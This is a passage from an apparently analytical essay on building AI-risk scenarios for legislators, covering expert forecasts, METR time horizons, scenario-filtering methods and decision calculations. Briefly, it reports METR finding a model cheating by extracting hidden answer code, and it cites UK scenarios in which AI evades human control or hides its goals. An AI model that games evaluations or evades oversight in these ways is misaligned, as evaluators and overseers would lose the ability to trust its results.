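The institute summarises the catastrophe results as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. This is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is about twelvefold. The difference in percentage points, however, grows from 0.9 in 2030 to 8 in 2100. The ratio probably falls partly because the scenarios only fix progress up to 2030. AI that develops slowly until then could still speed up, so by 2100 the two scenarios may have had similar technology for decades. The twelvefold figure also depends heavily on a very small estimate. If the median for slow progress by 2030 had been 0.2 percent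 instead of 0.08 percent, the ratio would have been five there too, and people probably cannot judge such small probabilities that finely.

The median risk can be five times higher in one scenario than in another even if most experts expect little or no difference between them. For example, three experts might put the risk by 2100 at 1, 2 and 10 percent respectively if progress is slow, and at 10, 2 and 12 percent if it is rapid. The medians are 2 and 10 percent, as in the survey, but only the first expert thinks the speed of progress matters much. The institute avoided this problem when it estimated AI's share of all catastrophic risk. It calculated the share for each respondent and then took the median, which was about 30 percent with slow progress and 67 percent with rapid progress. It could likewise calculate the ratio between scenarios for each respondent and then take the median.

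A median also leaves out the uncertainty around it. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, an earlier report on the panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. A legislator would want to know which of these the uncertainty comes from, because experts who disagree may have arguments worth hearing.

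The cybercrime question is better specified in most respects. It has a unit, a year and a data source, the losses that victims report to the FBI, which came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. Readers can therefore compare the forecasts with recent growth, which was about 27 percent a year between 2022 and 2025. The medians for 2031 imply growth of about 14 percent a year with slow progress and 22 percent with rapid progress, so even in the rapid scenario the median expert expects losses to grow more slowly than they have lately. Its weakness is that the total includes crimes in which AI played no part and would rise if more victims reported their losses to the FBI.

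The survey's results cannot rank policies, because both scenarios describe the speed of AI progress, which no government sets. The results may suggest that slowing AI down would reduce the risk, but the institute did not ask about any way of doing so. A tax on chips might have very different effects from a treaty, even if both slowed progress equally. As with any conditional forecast, part of the gap in forecast risk between the scenarios may also come from other things that experts associate with rapid progress.

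Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, come closer to having one. They surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, in three rounds that let the experts read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts gave estimates for a business-as-usual scenario and for one in which organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. Their average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 was 21.5 percent in the first scenario and 12 percent in the second. But "pragmatic efforts" is too vague for a legislature to enact, and the researchers acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

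### When the definition decides the result

Saeri and colleagues report a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030, while the Forecasting Research Institute's figure is 1 percent, even in its rapid scenario. Much of the gap probably comes from how they define "catastrophe". Saeri and colleagues include any event that causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy. The institute's definition requires something like 800 million deaths. The two panels also had different members and answered at different times, so nobody can say exactly how much of the gap is due to the definition.

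Definitions that join several thresholds with "or" can be especially misleading. The institute also asked about a smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62 percent, the median superforecaster at 70 percent, and the public at 35 percent. This definition equates one death with $2 billion in damage. Saeri and colleagues pair the same $100 billion with a million deaths, which equates one death with $100,000. An event that killed 60 people and did little damage would count only under the institute's definition, while one that killed nobody and did $110 billion in damage would count under both. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

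A definition can also exclude the event that a question seems to be about. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer. The National Law Review calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

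The institute nevertheless ruled that this did not count, because the government acted after the release. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic had released the models that Tuesday, so the ruling depended on a gap of about three days. Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* adds that the directive came ten days after President Trump's order on voluntary pre-release vetting. The Commerce Department had lifted the controls by July 1, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026).

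The institute applied its rule correctly, and the rule suits someone who wants to know when governments will start checking models before public release. It would be of very little use to a hospital that had built its software on Fable 5. The hospital would need to project a different outcome, such as the chance that a government action makes a model unavailable for more than a week.

### Time horizons as a measure of capability

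Many discussions of AI progress use a measure called the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and then has a model attempt the same tasks. Its 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that the model completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve such as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

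where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

The measure has a clear unit, and METR publishes it regularly, so it is an attractive response variable for the capability stage. But its value depends on choices that the headline number does not show. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95 percent interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gives more than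 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust.

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress. The best scoring rule depends on the purpose. A company that wants to hand work to the model should count cheating as failure, because the company did not get the work it asked for. An analyst of cyberattacks might reasonably count some cheating as success, because finding and exploiting a weakness in a computer system is the skill she is worried about.

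The success rate used to define a time horizon also affects how fast progress appears. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists horizons from METR's data at both a 50 percent and an 80 percent chance of success. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two months after GPT-5.2, and in that time the 50 percent horizon doubled from about 5.9 to 12 hours, while the 80 percent horizon rose only from about 66 to 70 minutes. The intervals around these numbers are wide, but a designer could describe the same two models as showing either very fast progress or almost none.

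Changing the tasks also changes the results. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. Designers of a scenario set that runs for several years therefore need to specify which version of the measure they use. They also need a plan for gaps in the data, because METR skips some models, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

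Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor can also raise difficulty by different amounts, depending on where it starts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If a scenario multiplies the time horizon by ten, the designer should give the starting point.

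Success on these tasks may not carry over well to other work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests. Those data come from the companies themselves and cover different tasks, so they are not conclusive, but METR's newest results point to a similar gap. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describe those capabilities as getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the update added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. So a time horizon is better evidence for a scenario about finding software flaws, where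 a computer can check the answer, than for one about AI taking over research.

### Reporting several outcomes

A policy that reduces the risk of attack may also have drawbacks, and a scenario set that omits them will favour the strictest option. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers some of the benefits that slower progress might forgo. The median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 is 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. The panel expects life satisfaction to stay almost flat whatever the pace. Measuring benefits only by life satisfaction would therefore suggest that slow progress forgoes almost nothing, even though the disease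 forecasts imply over a million more deaths a year by mid-century.

One response is to combine the outcomes into a single score. In multi-criteria decision analysis, the analyst puts each outcome on a common scale, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. Runge and colleagues mention this possibility, but epidemic modellers generally assess outcomes separately.

A single score can hide both the uncertainty in the survey estimates and the outcomes it leaves out. If the score is expected deaths by 2050, rapid progress looks worse than slow progress. Rapid progress raises the chance of a catastrophe by 4 percentage points, which at 800 million deaths adds 32 million expected deaths. Slow progress would add about 11.5 million deaths from the three diseases if the gap in deaths grew steadily from zero in 2030 to 1.15 million a year in 2050. But this calculation treats the panel's medians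 as averages, and the ranking would reverse if the difference in the chance of catastrophe were 1 point instead of 4, because rapid progress would then add only 8 million expected deaths. The score also excludes economic growth, the other effects on life expectancy and everything after 2050.

Concentration of power is even harder to add. The Forecasting Research Institute measures something close to it by counting how many of the ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit classes as authoritarian, currently China and Russia. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gives a roughly 25 percent chance that the count reaches four or more by 2040. Without that assumption, the median expert expects the count to stay about the same. These results are hard to compare, because a count that will probably stay at two could still have a 25 percent chance of reaching four. The count would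 also miss a company that became very powerful inside a country that remained democratic.

Reporting the outcomes side by side lets readers apply their own weights. The designer can still help by working out which weights would change the decision. In the example, if hacking skill grows fast, the chance of a billion-dollar attack is 20 percent with voluntary access and 12 percent with a compulsory 30-day review. Suppose that a 60-day review would lower it to 11 percent. Suppose also that the average delay to a release is 5 days under the voluntary system, 30 days with the shorter review and 60 days with the longer one. Moving from the voluntary system to the 30-day review adds about 3 days of delay for each percentage point of risk it removes. Moving from there to the 60-day review adds another 30 days and removes one more point. The 30-day review is therefore best for anyone who would accept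 more than 3 but fewer than 30 days of delay to remove a point of risk. The legislator only needs to decide whether her own weight falls in that range.

She should make this comparison only between outcomes that matter separately. A score that included hacking skill, the number of break-ins and the money lost would count much of the same harm three times, since each leads to the next. The report can still include the earlier outcomes to explain why the losses change, but the score should give them no weight.

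## Choosing which factors to vary, and how far

Dozens of factors could affect the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack, but a legislator can compare only a handful of scenarios, so the designer must choose a few factors to vary. Runge and colleagues call this choice an implicit sensitivity analysis. Someone who picks two uncertainties out of 30 is guessing that the other 28 matter less, and it is better to state that guess and test it where possible.

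### From a long list to a few axes

The designer starts by listing everything that might change the outcome. It helps to go through the chain from capability to harm one stage at a time, because people tend to think of many factors at the stage they know best and few at the others. She then names the decision maker and sorts the list into that person's levers and uncertainties.

The levers are usually easier to find than the uncertainties. In the COVID-19 hub, they often came directly from questions that officials were already asking. For frontier AI, the bills before Congress contain many of them, such as the length of a review or the power to block a release. Nobody supplies a similar list of uncertainties, so the designer has to screen them herself, using a rough prototype model or estimates from a few experts. Either way, she moves one uncertainty from a low to a high value, holds the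 others at middle values, and records what happens under each policy option.

Suppose the legislator would accept the drawbacks of compulsory review if it reduced the risk by at least 5 percentage points. Screening might then give these invented results.

| Uncertainty, from low to high | Risk with voluntary access | Points that compulsory review removes | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of hacking skill | 5% to 20% | 3 to 8 | Axis |
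| Share of dangerous capabilities that reviewers catch | 13% to 11% | 1 to 9 | Axis |
| Time to repair software flaws | 10% to 18% | 6 to 7 | Sample |
| Number of frontier developers | 11% to 13% | 6 to 6 | Fix |

Repair time has a large effect on the risk, so a bank would want it on an axis. But it does not affect the legislator's vote, because compulsory review removes more than 5 points whether repairs are quick or slow. The reviewers' skill matters more to the vote than anything else in the table, but it hardly matters while access is voluntary, so a designer who looked only at the risk under the present rule would drop it. The designer therefore needs to screen each uncertainty under every option, checking its effect on the difference between options as well as on the outcome itself.

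Changing one factor at a time can miss factors that matter only in combination. For example, slow repairs might do little harm unless hacking skill also grows fast. A designer who suspects this kind of interaction should change both factors together before dropping either.

She now has one lever and two uncertainties, which give eight scenarios if each factor has two levels. If that is too many, she could keep the reviewers' skill as the only uncertainty, because it changes the benefit of review by 8 points, while the growth of hacking skill changes it by 5.

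The designer also has to decide how to handle every other factor. She can fix one that hardly matters, such as the number of developers here. If a factor affects the risk and experts can give a range for it, as with repair time, she can have the modellers sample from that range. She might leave other questions to the modellers' judgement, such as how an attack on one software company spreads to its customers. Experts may have rival theories about this, and if she imposed one, the models' results would differ less than the experts' views do. The COVID-19 hub let its teams decide many such questions but often set bounds on a few influential ones, including how fast immunity fades.

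Some assumptions about the future also change estimates of the present. As Runge and colleagues point out, if immunity fades quickly, it has already been fading quickly, so a model fitted to past data will start that scenario from a different point. Likewise, if reviewers catch few dangerous capabilities, AI models on the market today probably have some that nobody has noticed. The designer should tell the modellers whether their scenarios may start from different estimates of the present.

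### Setting the levels

When a lever is a choice between specific options, the options are the levels. If the lever is continuous, like the budget of a programme to repair software flaws, the designer can pick levels that bracket what different budgets could achieve.

She also needs a baseline, but a scenario with no policy, like the hub's scenario without vaccination, is not always the right one. Suppose that, with fast growth in hacking skill, the chance of the attack is 24 percent if the government reviews no models, 20 percent with voluntary access and 12 percent with compulsory review. Compulsory review removes 12 points compared with no review. The voluntary system already removes 4 of those, so the legislator voting on the American AI Security Act should count only the other 8. An official defending the whole budget for government testing could reasonably count all 12.

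When there is too little data to calculate a confidence interval for an uncertainty, Runge and colleagues suggest setting its levels from published research, expert opinion or surveys. The hub, for instance, used surveys of people's willingness to be vaccinated. Most levels in AI scenarios will have to come from experts. The designer could use the range a typical expert gives, or the central estimates of a fairly optimistic expert and a fairly pessimistic one. The second approach suits questions on which experts disagree, because each side can find its own view in the table.

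Levels that look moderate separately can be extreme together. If two factors are each set at the bad end of a 90 percent interval, each has a 5 percent chance of turning out worse than its level. If the factors are independent, the chance that both do is 1 in 400, and adding a third factor lowers it to 1 in 8,000. Such a scenario may suit horizon scanning, but it would mislead a hospital that took it for an ordinary bad year. For a 5 percent chance that both factors turn out worse, the designer would set each level at about the 78th percentile, or higher if the factors tend to turn out badly together.

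The distance between levels involves another compromise. Levels that are far apart make an effect easier to distinguish from noise and the results apply to a wider range of conditions, but levels that are close together make it safer to assume that the effect changes in a straight line between them. For example, with fast growth in hacking skill, the legislator's risk is 20 percent with voluntary access, 12 percent with a 30-day review and 11 percent with a 60-day review. A designer who compared only voluntary access and the 60-day review would see a clear 9-point difference. But if she assumed that a 30-day review gives a result halfway between them, she would put the risk at 15.5 percent and greatly underestimate how much the shorter review helps. If she instead compared a 30-day review with a 35-day one, the difference would probably be too small to detect.

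A middle level solves this problem but adds scenarios, so it makes sense only where there is some reason to expect a nonlinear effect. There is such a reason here, because reviewers probably find the most obvious dangers first.

### Levels that contain many measures

The survey by Saeri and colleagues has one policy factor with two levels, business as usual and "pragmatic mitigations." The experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 10 percent for 18 of 24 risks under business as usual, but for only five with the mitigations. The mitigations could include anything from better testing to new liability laws, so although the result seems to strongly support taking some action, it doesn't show which mitigations the experts thought would work.

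The researchers kept the description short because they feared that a more specific one, such as a percentage of GDP, would make experts focus on a number whose practical meaning even specialists would not know. The choice is defensible for their main aim, which was to rank risks rather than policies. They also did not ask the experts which mitigations would be effective.

The bundle also makes differences between risks hard to interpret. The estimated chance of catastrophe from competition between developers and states fell from about 17 percent to 7, while the chance from the centralisation of power fell from 18 percent to 11. Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons why some risks fell by more percentage points than others: experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, mitigations may already be under way, or the risks may have started higher. The third reason cannot explain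 this pair, because the centralisation of power started slightly higher and fell less. Experts may think competition is easier to restrain than the centralisation of power. But each expert rated only risks in their own field, so the two groups may also have had different policies in mind.

The count of five also depends on the threshold. With the mitigations, three of those risks were at 12 percent and two at 11 percent, so a threshold of 13 percent would have left none.

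Varying a policy package as a whole may not show how much each part contributes. Suppose a bill creates one programme to find software flaws and another to repair them, and the bill lowers the risk from 20 percent to 8 percent. The search programme might account for the whole reduction, or the repair programme might. Or each might need the other, since finding a flaw is useless if nobody repairs it. Two more scenarios, each with only one of the programmes, would distinguish these explanations. If the budget allows only one more scenario, the designer could remove the programme that Congress is more likely to cut.

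Sometimes it makes sense to vary a whole package of policies at once, for example when a legislator has to vote on a bill and cannot amend it. A generous package can also show the most that policy could achieve. If even that barely changes the risk, there is little point in testing its parts one by one.

### Removing combinations that make no sense

Adding factors soon produces too many combinations to describe, some of them contradictory. General morphological analysis reduces their number. The analyst gives each factor a few possible states, checks the states in pairs, and deletes every combination containing two states that could not occur together. With yes-or-no factors, ruling out one pair removes a quarter of all combinations, so a few judgements can shorten the list a great deal.

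Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, applied a version of the method to AI. They used 14 factors, including the speed of AI's take-off, the location of its developers and the strength of international governance. Each factor had three or four states, which made 15,116,544 combinations. They asked people working on AI and on risk to rate each state separately, and received 79 sets of ratings for likelihood and 42 for impact. They thought fewer people rated impact because doing so required more speculation.

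Their version is weak at the most important step, checking which states are compatible. The only example they give of an inconsistent pair is a factor matched with itself. For the remaining pairs, they averaged the likelihood ratings of the two states, which cannot show whether the states are compatible. Respondents gave a fast take-off a likelihood of 45 out of 100 and low AI capability a likelihood of 27, so the average for the pair would be 36, although AI could hardly take off fast and remain weak. The researchers then used a computer to group similar pairs into scenarios. Their grouping method lets the user choose the number of groups, so the number of scenarios was a choice rather than a finding.

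Cross-impact balance replaces the yes-or-no judgement with a score. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, which has not been peer-reviewed, describe the method and apply it to Germany's energy transition. Experts score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, from −3 to +3. In a scenario z, the total support for state l of factor j is

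θ(j, l) = Σ C(i → j; z_i, l), summed over all factors i other than j,

where z_i is the state of factor i in the scenario and C is the experts' score for its influence. A scenario is consistent if every factor is in the state with the most support, with ties allowed.

An invented AI example has three factors with two states each: the growth of hacking skill (slow or fast), rivalry between developers (mild or intense) and testing before release (thorough or hasty). Experts might think that fast growth alarms developers into testing more, but that intense rivalry pushes them more strongly toward hasty testing.

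| Influence on testing | Thorough | Hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Fast growth of hacking skill | +1 | −1 |
| Intense rivalry | −2 | +2 |
| Total | −1 | +1 |

Thorough testing is therefore inconsistent with fast growth and intense rivalry together, although an analyst who considered the factors in pairs might have allowed all three. Suppose also that fast growth and intense rivalry promote each other, as do slow growth and mild rivalry. Suppose too that mild rivalry favours thorough testing. If there are no other influences, only two of the eight combinations are consistent. One has fast growth, intense rivalry and hasty testing, and the other has slow growth, mild rivalry and thorough testing.

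This result could seriously distort a policy comparison, because the method has removed the future with fast growth, intense rivalry and thorough testing, which a law on testing would try to bring about. The scores describe what happens if nobody intervenes, whereas a decision maker sets a lever from outside. The designer should therefore set the lever to each of its levels in turn and check only the other factors for consistency. In the example, each of the two surviving backgrounds would then appear once with thorough testing and once with hasty testing, giving four useful scenarios. The same precaution applies to morphological analysis.

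The scoring also takes a lot of work. Ross and Ross used 15 factors with three states each, which requires 1,890 scores. They had one language model play a panel of five experts and argue about the scores. This is much cheaper than a workshop, but simulated experts that come from a single model may well share its mistakes. Their robustness test is more useful for AI risk. They add random errors to the scores and count how often each scenario remains consistent. If small changes to guessed scores eliminate a scenario, there is little reason to trust the filter that selected it.

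Ross and Ross warn that a consistent scenario may still not make a coherent story. They also acknowledge that the method looks for stable combinations and does not explicitly model sudden breaks. This is a serious limitation for frontier AI, where a break with past trends is one of the main worries.

### The UK government's scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures for British policymakers. Its researchers built the scenarios from six "critical uncertainties", factors that they judged both influential and very hard to predict. The six are AI capability, security, adoption, worker displacement, global cooperation, and the distribution of frontier development and access to models. Each has a scale from 1 to 5, with a written description at both ends. A 1 for security, for example, means that AI systems often evade human control and malicious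 use is severe and widespread.

The ends of the scales are plausible bounds for 2030 rather than absolute limits. Even at 1 on the capability scale, AI is substantially more capable than it is today.

The office followed much the same method for an earlier set in 2023. It started with five uncertainties and took two extremes of each, which gave 32 combinations. Researchers used morphological analysis to reduce these to 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. In the new set, the office separated worker displacement from adoption, because the old factor had combined how widely people use AI with how it affects their jobs.

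| Scenario | AI capability by 2030 | Other main features |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited adoption; defences contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Better than humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Open models nearly match closed ones; misuse is widespread |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most humans at most cognitive tasks | Shared safety standards; people stay involved in most work |
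| Transformation Economy | Equal to most humans at most cognitive tasks | Large job losses; profits go mostly abroad |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | An arms race; AI systems with concealed goals |

The middle level shows how quickly levels can go out of date. In the survey by Kilian and colleagues four years earlier, respondents thought AI that could do a substantial share of cognitive tasks would most likely arrive in 20 to 40 years.

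The scenarios leave out any intervention by the UK government so that departments can try out their own policies. A department could estimate how a fund for repairing software flaws would perform in each of the five futures, and compare this with doing nothing. This would cross a policy lever with a set of uncertainties. Without a lever, officials can use the set to find weaknesses in a plan, but not to measure what a policy would achieve. The office's finding that AI could do serious harm "without government intervention" does not show which intervention would help.

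The omission may also be incomplete. The Augmented Growth scenario depends on allies agreeing on safety standards, and Britain would presumably take part in the negotiations, so the scenario already assumes an outcome that British diplomats could influence.

The scenarios are difficult to compare because several factors change at once. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, but Open Frontier scores 5 rather than 3 for distribution and 2 rather than 4 for security. Adoption is also higher in Open Frontier, and the slowdown has a different cause, since conflict disrupts the supply of computing power there. Readers therefore cannot attribute the extra harm in Open Frontier to open models alone. Take-Off is the only scenario with the most capable AI, and it also has poor security and little cooperation, so the set cannot show whether equally rapid progress would be much safer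 with better security. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that other combinations are possible, such as high capability with low adoption.

The office prefers narratives to calculations and chose not to estimate how likely each future is. It argues that scenarios help people explore how trends might interact when the uncertainty is too deep for more data or probabilities to resolve. That argument is persuasive for alliances and public trust in 2030. It is weaker for capability, which analysts can track from year to year, and the office itself suggests using the scenarios for early warning.

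### The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published *The future of AI* as part of its project Advanced AI Possible Futures. The scenarios vary along two axes, the speed of progress and whether one dominant actor or many competing actors develop advanced AI. In the fast case, AI that automates research leads quickly to autonomous, general-purpose agents. In the gradual case, progress levels off and AI remains more specialised. The five scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings.

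Two axes with two levels each make only four combinations, too few to distinguish five scenarios. The other differences come from factors that the Centre for Future Generations chose through a longer screening process. It began with 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI and kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible, dropping those it considered too far upstream or downstream in the chain of causes. Job losses, for instance, were too far downstream because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes.

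This is a sensible way to avoid varying the same thing twice, but it can remove the factors a policymaker most needs. A downstream factor such as job losses may be worth measuring as an outcome even if it is a poor choice of factor to vary. The upstream factors may include ones the policymaker can change. The centre dropped information security at AI companies because it mainly affects whether powerful models leak and whether rivals catch up. But a government could require better security, whereas it cannot directly decide how far one company is ahead of another, a factor the centre kept.

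The centre gave each of the nine factors a yes-or-no definition. A "clear front-runner", for example, is a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors. It then applied morphological analysis to the 512 combinations, working through pairs and triplets of states. It ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, reasoning that governments would not see AI as urgent enough. This is questionable, because governments might start racing when they expect automation, before anyone has achieved it.

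The centre also dropped combinations with powerful open models but no large-scale misuse. It considered them plausible but less relevant to policy, and it wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. In the remaining combinations, powerful open models always come with large-scale misuse, so someone who used these combinations to judge a ban on open models would overestimate its benefit.

The paired endings come closer to an experiment, because both share the same history up to a point. In Plateau, a fictional company, FrontierAI, starts an enormous training run in 2027. In the first ending, the run disappoints, investors lose interest, and AI gradually becomes an ordinary tool. In the second, the run succeeds, and a rival then openly releases a comparable model. Outsiders remove its safeguards, and criminals use it against small companies and local governments.

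A reader can follow how each event leads to the next and notice where somebody might have acted differently, such as when few people heed the rival's warning to improve their defences. But a reader cannot tell from the two endings whether a ban on open release would have prevented the attacks, because FrontierAI's success also differs between them. A third ending, in which the run succeeds and the rival keeps its model closed, would isolate the effect of the release.

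The two endings of Arms Race form a cleaner contrast. The researchers first assumed that a race would end in acute conflict. Some of the experts they consulted thought a long standoff was just as possible, so the researchers wrote an ending for each outcome.

The centre says it wrote its scenarios year by year because short-term changes in AI can alter the strategic situation. It gave no likelihoods so that readers would consider each future and the decisions that might lead to it. It also argues that AI changes too fast for historical comparisons to be very useful, and that foresight for governing technology has no standard method yet. It describes its approach as pragmatic and does not claim that others could replicate it.

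The computing power used for the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in the Plateau scenario and 3.5-fold in the Take-off scenario. The researchers chose these rates to fit the stories, so the gap between them is an assumption and is not evidence of what would make computing power grow faster.

They finished the work in April 2025, and some of the levels are now out of date. In Plateau, progress levels off by late 2026. In the UK government's two slow scenarios, progress slows only after 2028. The Government Office for Science reports that METR's 50 percent time horizon rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Anyone reusing the centre's gradual level now would at least have to move its dates.

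## Crossing policy options with uncertainties

Readers cannot rank policies using only the UK government's scenarios or those of the Centre for Future Generations, because neither set has a policy lever as an axis. Scenarios that vary only policy levers let readers rank policies, but only under one view of the future, which may be wrong. Crossing a lever with an uncertainty avoids both problems, because readers can see whether the best policy stays the same across different futures.

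Runge and colleagues compare this layout to a randomised block design, in which experimenters group similar plots into blocks and try every treatment in each block. An agronomist who suspects that a fertiliser helps on clay but not on sand would test it on both. The test would show her whether her advice should depend on a farmer's soil, which she cannot choose.

### A testing rule under slow and fast progress

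Suppose a legislature is considering a rule that would require developers to test new models for dangerous capabilities before release. An analyst projects the expected losses over the next four years, in billions of dollars, including both the damage AI does and the cost of the rule, such as delays to useful products. The numbers are invented.

| | Slow progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| No testing rule | 10 | 60 |
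| Testing rule | 20 | 35 |

The rule costs more than it saves if progress is slow, because models can then do little damage, but it saves more than it costs if progress is fast. An analyst who varied only the rate of progress would learn that fast progress leads to more damage, but not what to do about it. If she varied only the rule and assumed slow progress, she would advise against the rule.

Let L(a, s) be the expected loss with policy a and rate of progress s. The effect of the rule at a given rate is

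Δ(s) = L(rule, s) − L(no rule, s),

which is +10 with slow progress and −25 with fast progress. The main effect of the rule is the average of its effects across the levels of the other factor:

main effect = [Δ(slow) + Δ(fast)] / 2 = (10 − 25) / 2 = −7.5.

The interaction is the difference between them:

interaction = Δ(fast) − Δ(slow) = −25 − 10 = −35.

Calculating from the columns instead of the rows gives the same interaction. Fast progress adds 50 to the losses without the rule and 15 with it, and 15 − 50 is also −35. Some statisticians halve this number when they define an interaction, so a report should give the formula it uses.

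The main effect of the rule is an average saving of $7.5 billion, which matches neither column. It also weights the two rates of progress equally. If fast progress has only a 40 percent chance, the weighted average is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 25 = −4, a saving of $4 billion.

An interaction does not always change which option is better. In the legislator's table for the American AI Security Act, compulsory review reduces the risk by 3 points if hacking skill grows slowly and by 8 points if it grows fast. The interaction is therefore 5 points, but review is better in both cases if she considers only the risk. If she also counts the drawbacks of review, and considers them as bad as 5 points of risk, review is worse by 2 points with slow growth and better by 3 with fast growth.

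The choice of unit can change the direction of an interaction. Review cuts the risk of an attack from 5 to 2 percent with slow growth, and from 20 to 12 percent with fast growth. Its effect is therefore larger with fast growth if the analyst reports percentage points (8 against 3), but larger with slow growth if she reports relative reductions (60 percent against 40 percent). The legislator should use percentage points, because an 8-point reduction prevents more expected damage than a 3-point reduction, and review does not cost less when the risk is small.

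### The value of knowing first

With a 40 percent chance of fast progress, the expected loss without the testing rule is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 30. With the rule it is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 35 = 26, so a legislature that has to decide now should adopt the rule.

If it could learn the rate of progress before deciding, it would skip the rule when progress was slow and adopt it when progress was fast. The expected loss would then be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 35 = 20. The information is therefore worth 6, or $6 billion. Decision analysts call this the expected value of perfect information (EVPI):

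EVPI = min over a of [Σ p(s) L(a, s)] − Σ p(s) [min over a of L(a, s)],

where p(s) is the probability of s and both sums run over its levels. The first term is the expected loss from the best single choice. The second is the expected loss when the decision maker can choose separately for each level. The EVPI is zero when the same option is best at every level that could occur, however much the losses themselves vary.

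The two options are equally good when 10 + 50p = 20 + 15p, where p is the probability of fast progress. This gives p = 2/7, or about 29 percent. The legislature should adopt the rule if p is higher than that and do without it if p is lower.

| Chance of fast progress | Loss without rule | Loss with rule | Loss if the legislature knows first | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 21.5 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
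| 2/7 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 17.1 | 7.1 |
| 40% | 30 | 26 | 20 | 6 |
| 80% | 50 | 32 | 30 | 2 |

Information is most valuable at the switching point, a 29 percent chance of fast progress, because the legislature is most likely to choose wrongly there. Two experts who put the chance at 40 and 80 percent would both vote for the rule despite their large disagreement. If the experts' estimates fall on both sides of 29 percent, the legislature may prefer to compare the options by regret, meaning the extra loss from choosing an option that turns out not to be the best.

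Research can't give perfect information about the future of AI, so the EVPI is only an upper limit on what research is worth. Suppose a study predicts the rate of progress correctly 80 percent of the time, whether progress is slow or fast. If it predicts slow progress, the chance of fast progress falls from 40 percent to 14 percent, and the legislature should drop the rule. The expected loss with the study is 23.2, so the study is worth 2.8, compared with the EVPI of 6. A study that is right 60 percent of the time is worth nothing, because the legislature would adopt the rule whatever the study found. If that study predicted slow progress, the chance of fast progress would still be 31 percent, which is high enough to justify the rule.

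Losses also accrue while a legislature waits for information. Suppose they accrue evenly over the four years and the rate of progress becomes clear after one. If the legislature waits without a rule, it expects to lose 7.5 in the first year and 15 in the other three, or 22.5 in total. If it adopts the rule now and repeals it should progress prove slow, it expects to lose 6.5 and then 15, or 21.5. Both plans have lower expected losses than a permanent rule, at 26, and the repealable rule has the lowest. But legislatures often find it hard to repeal a rule. Damage from fast progress might also come mostly in the later years, which would favor waiting.

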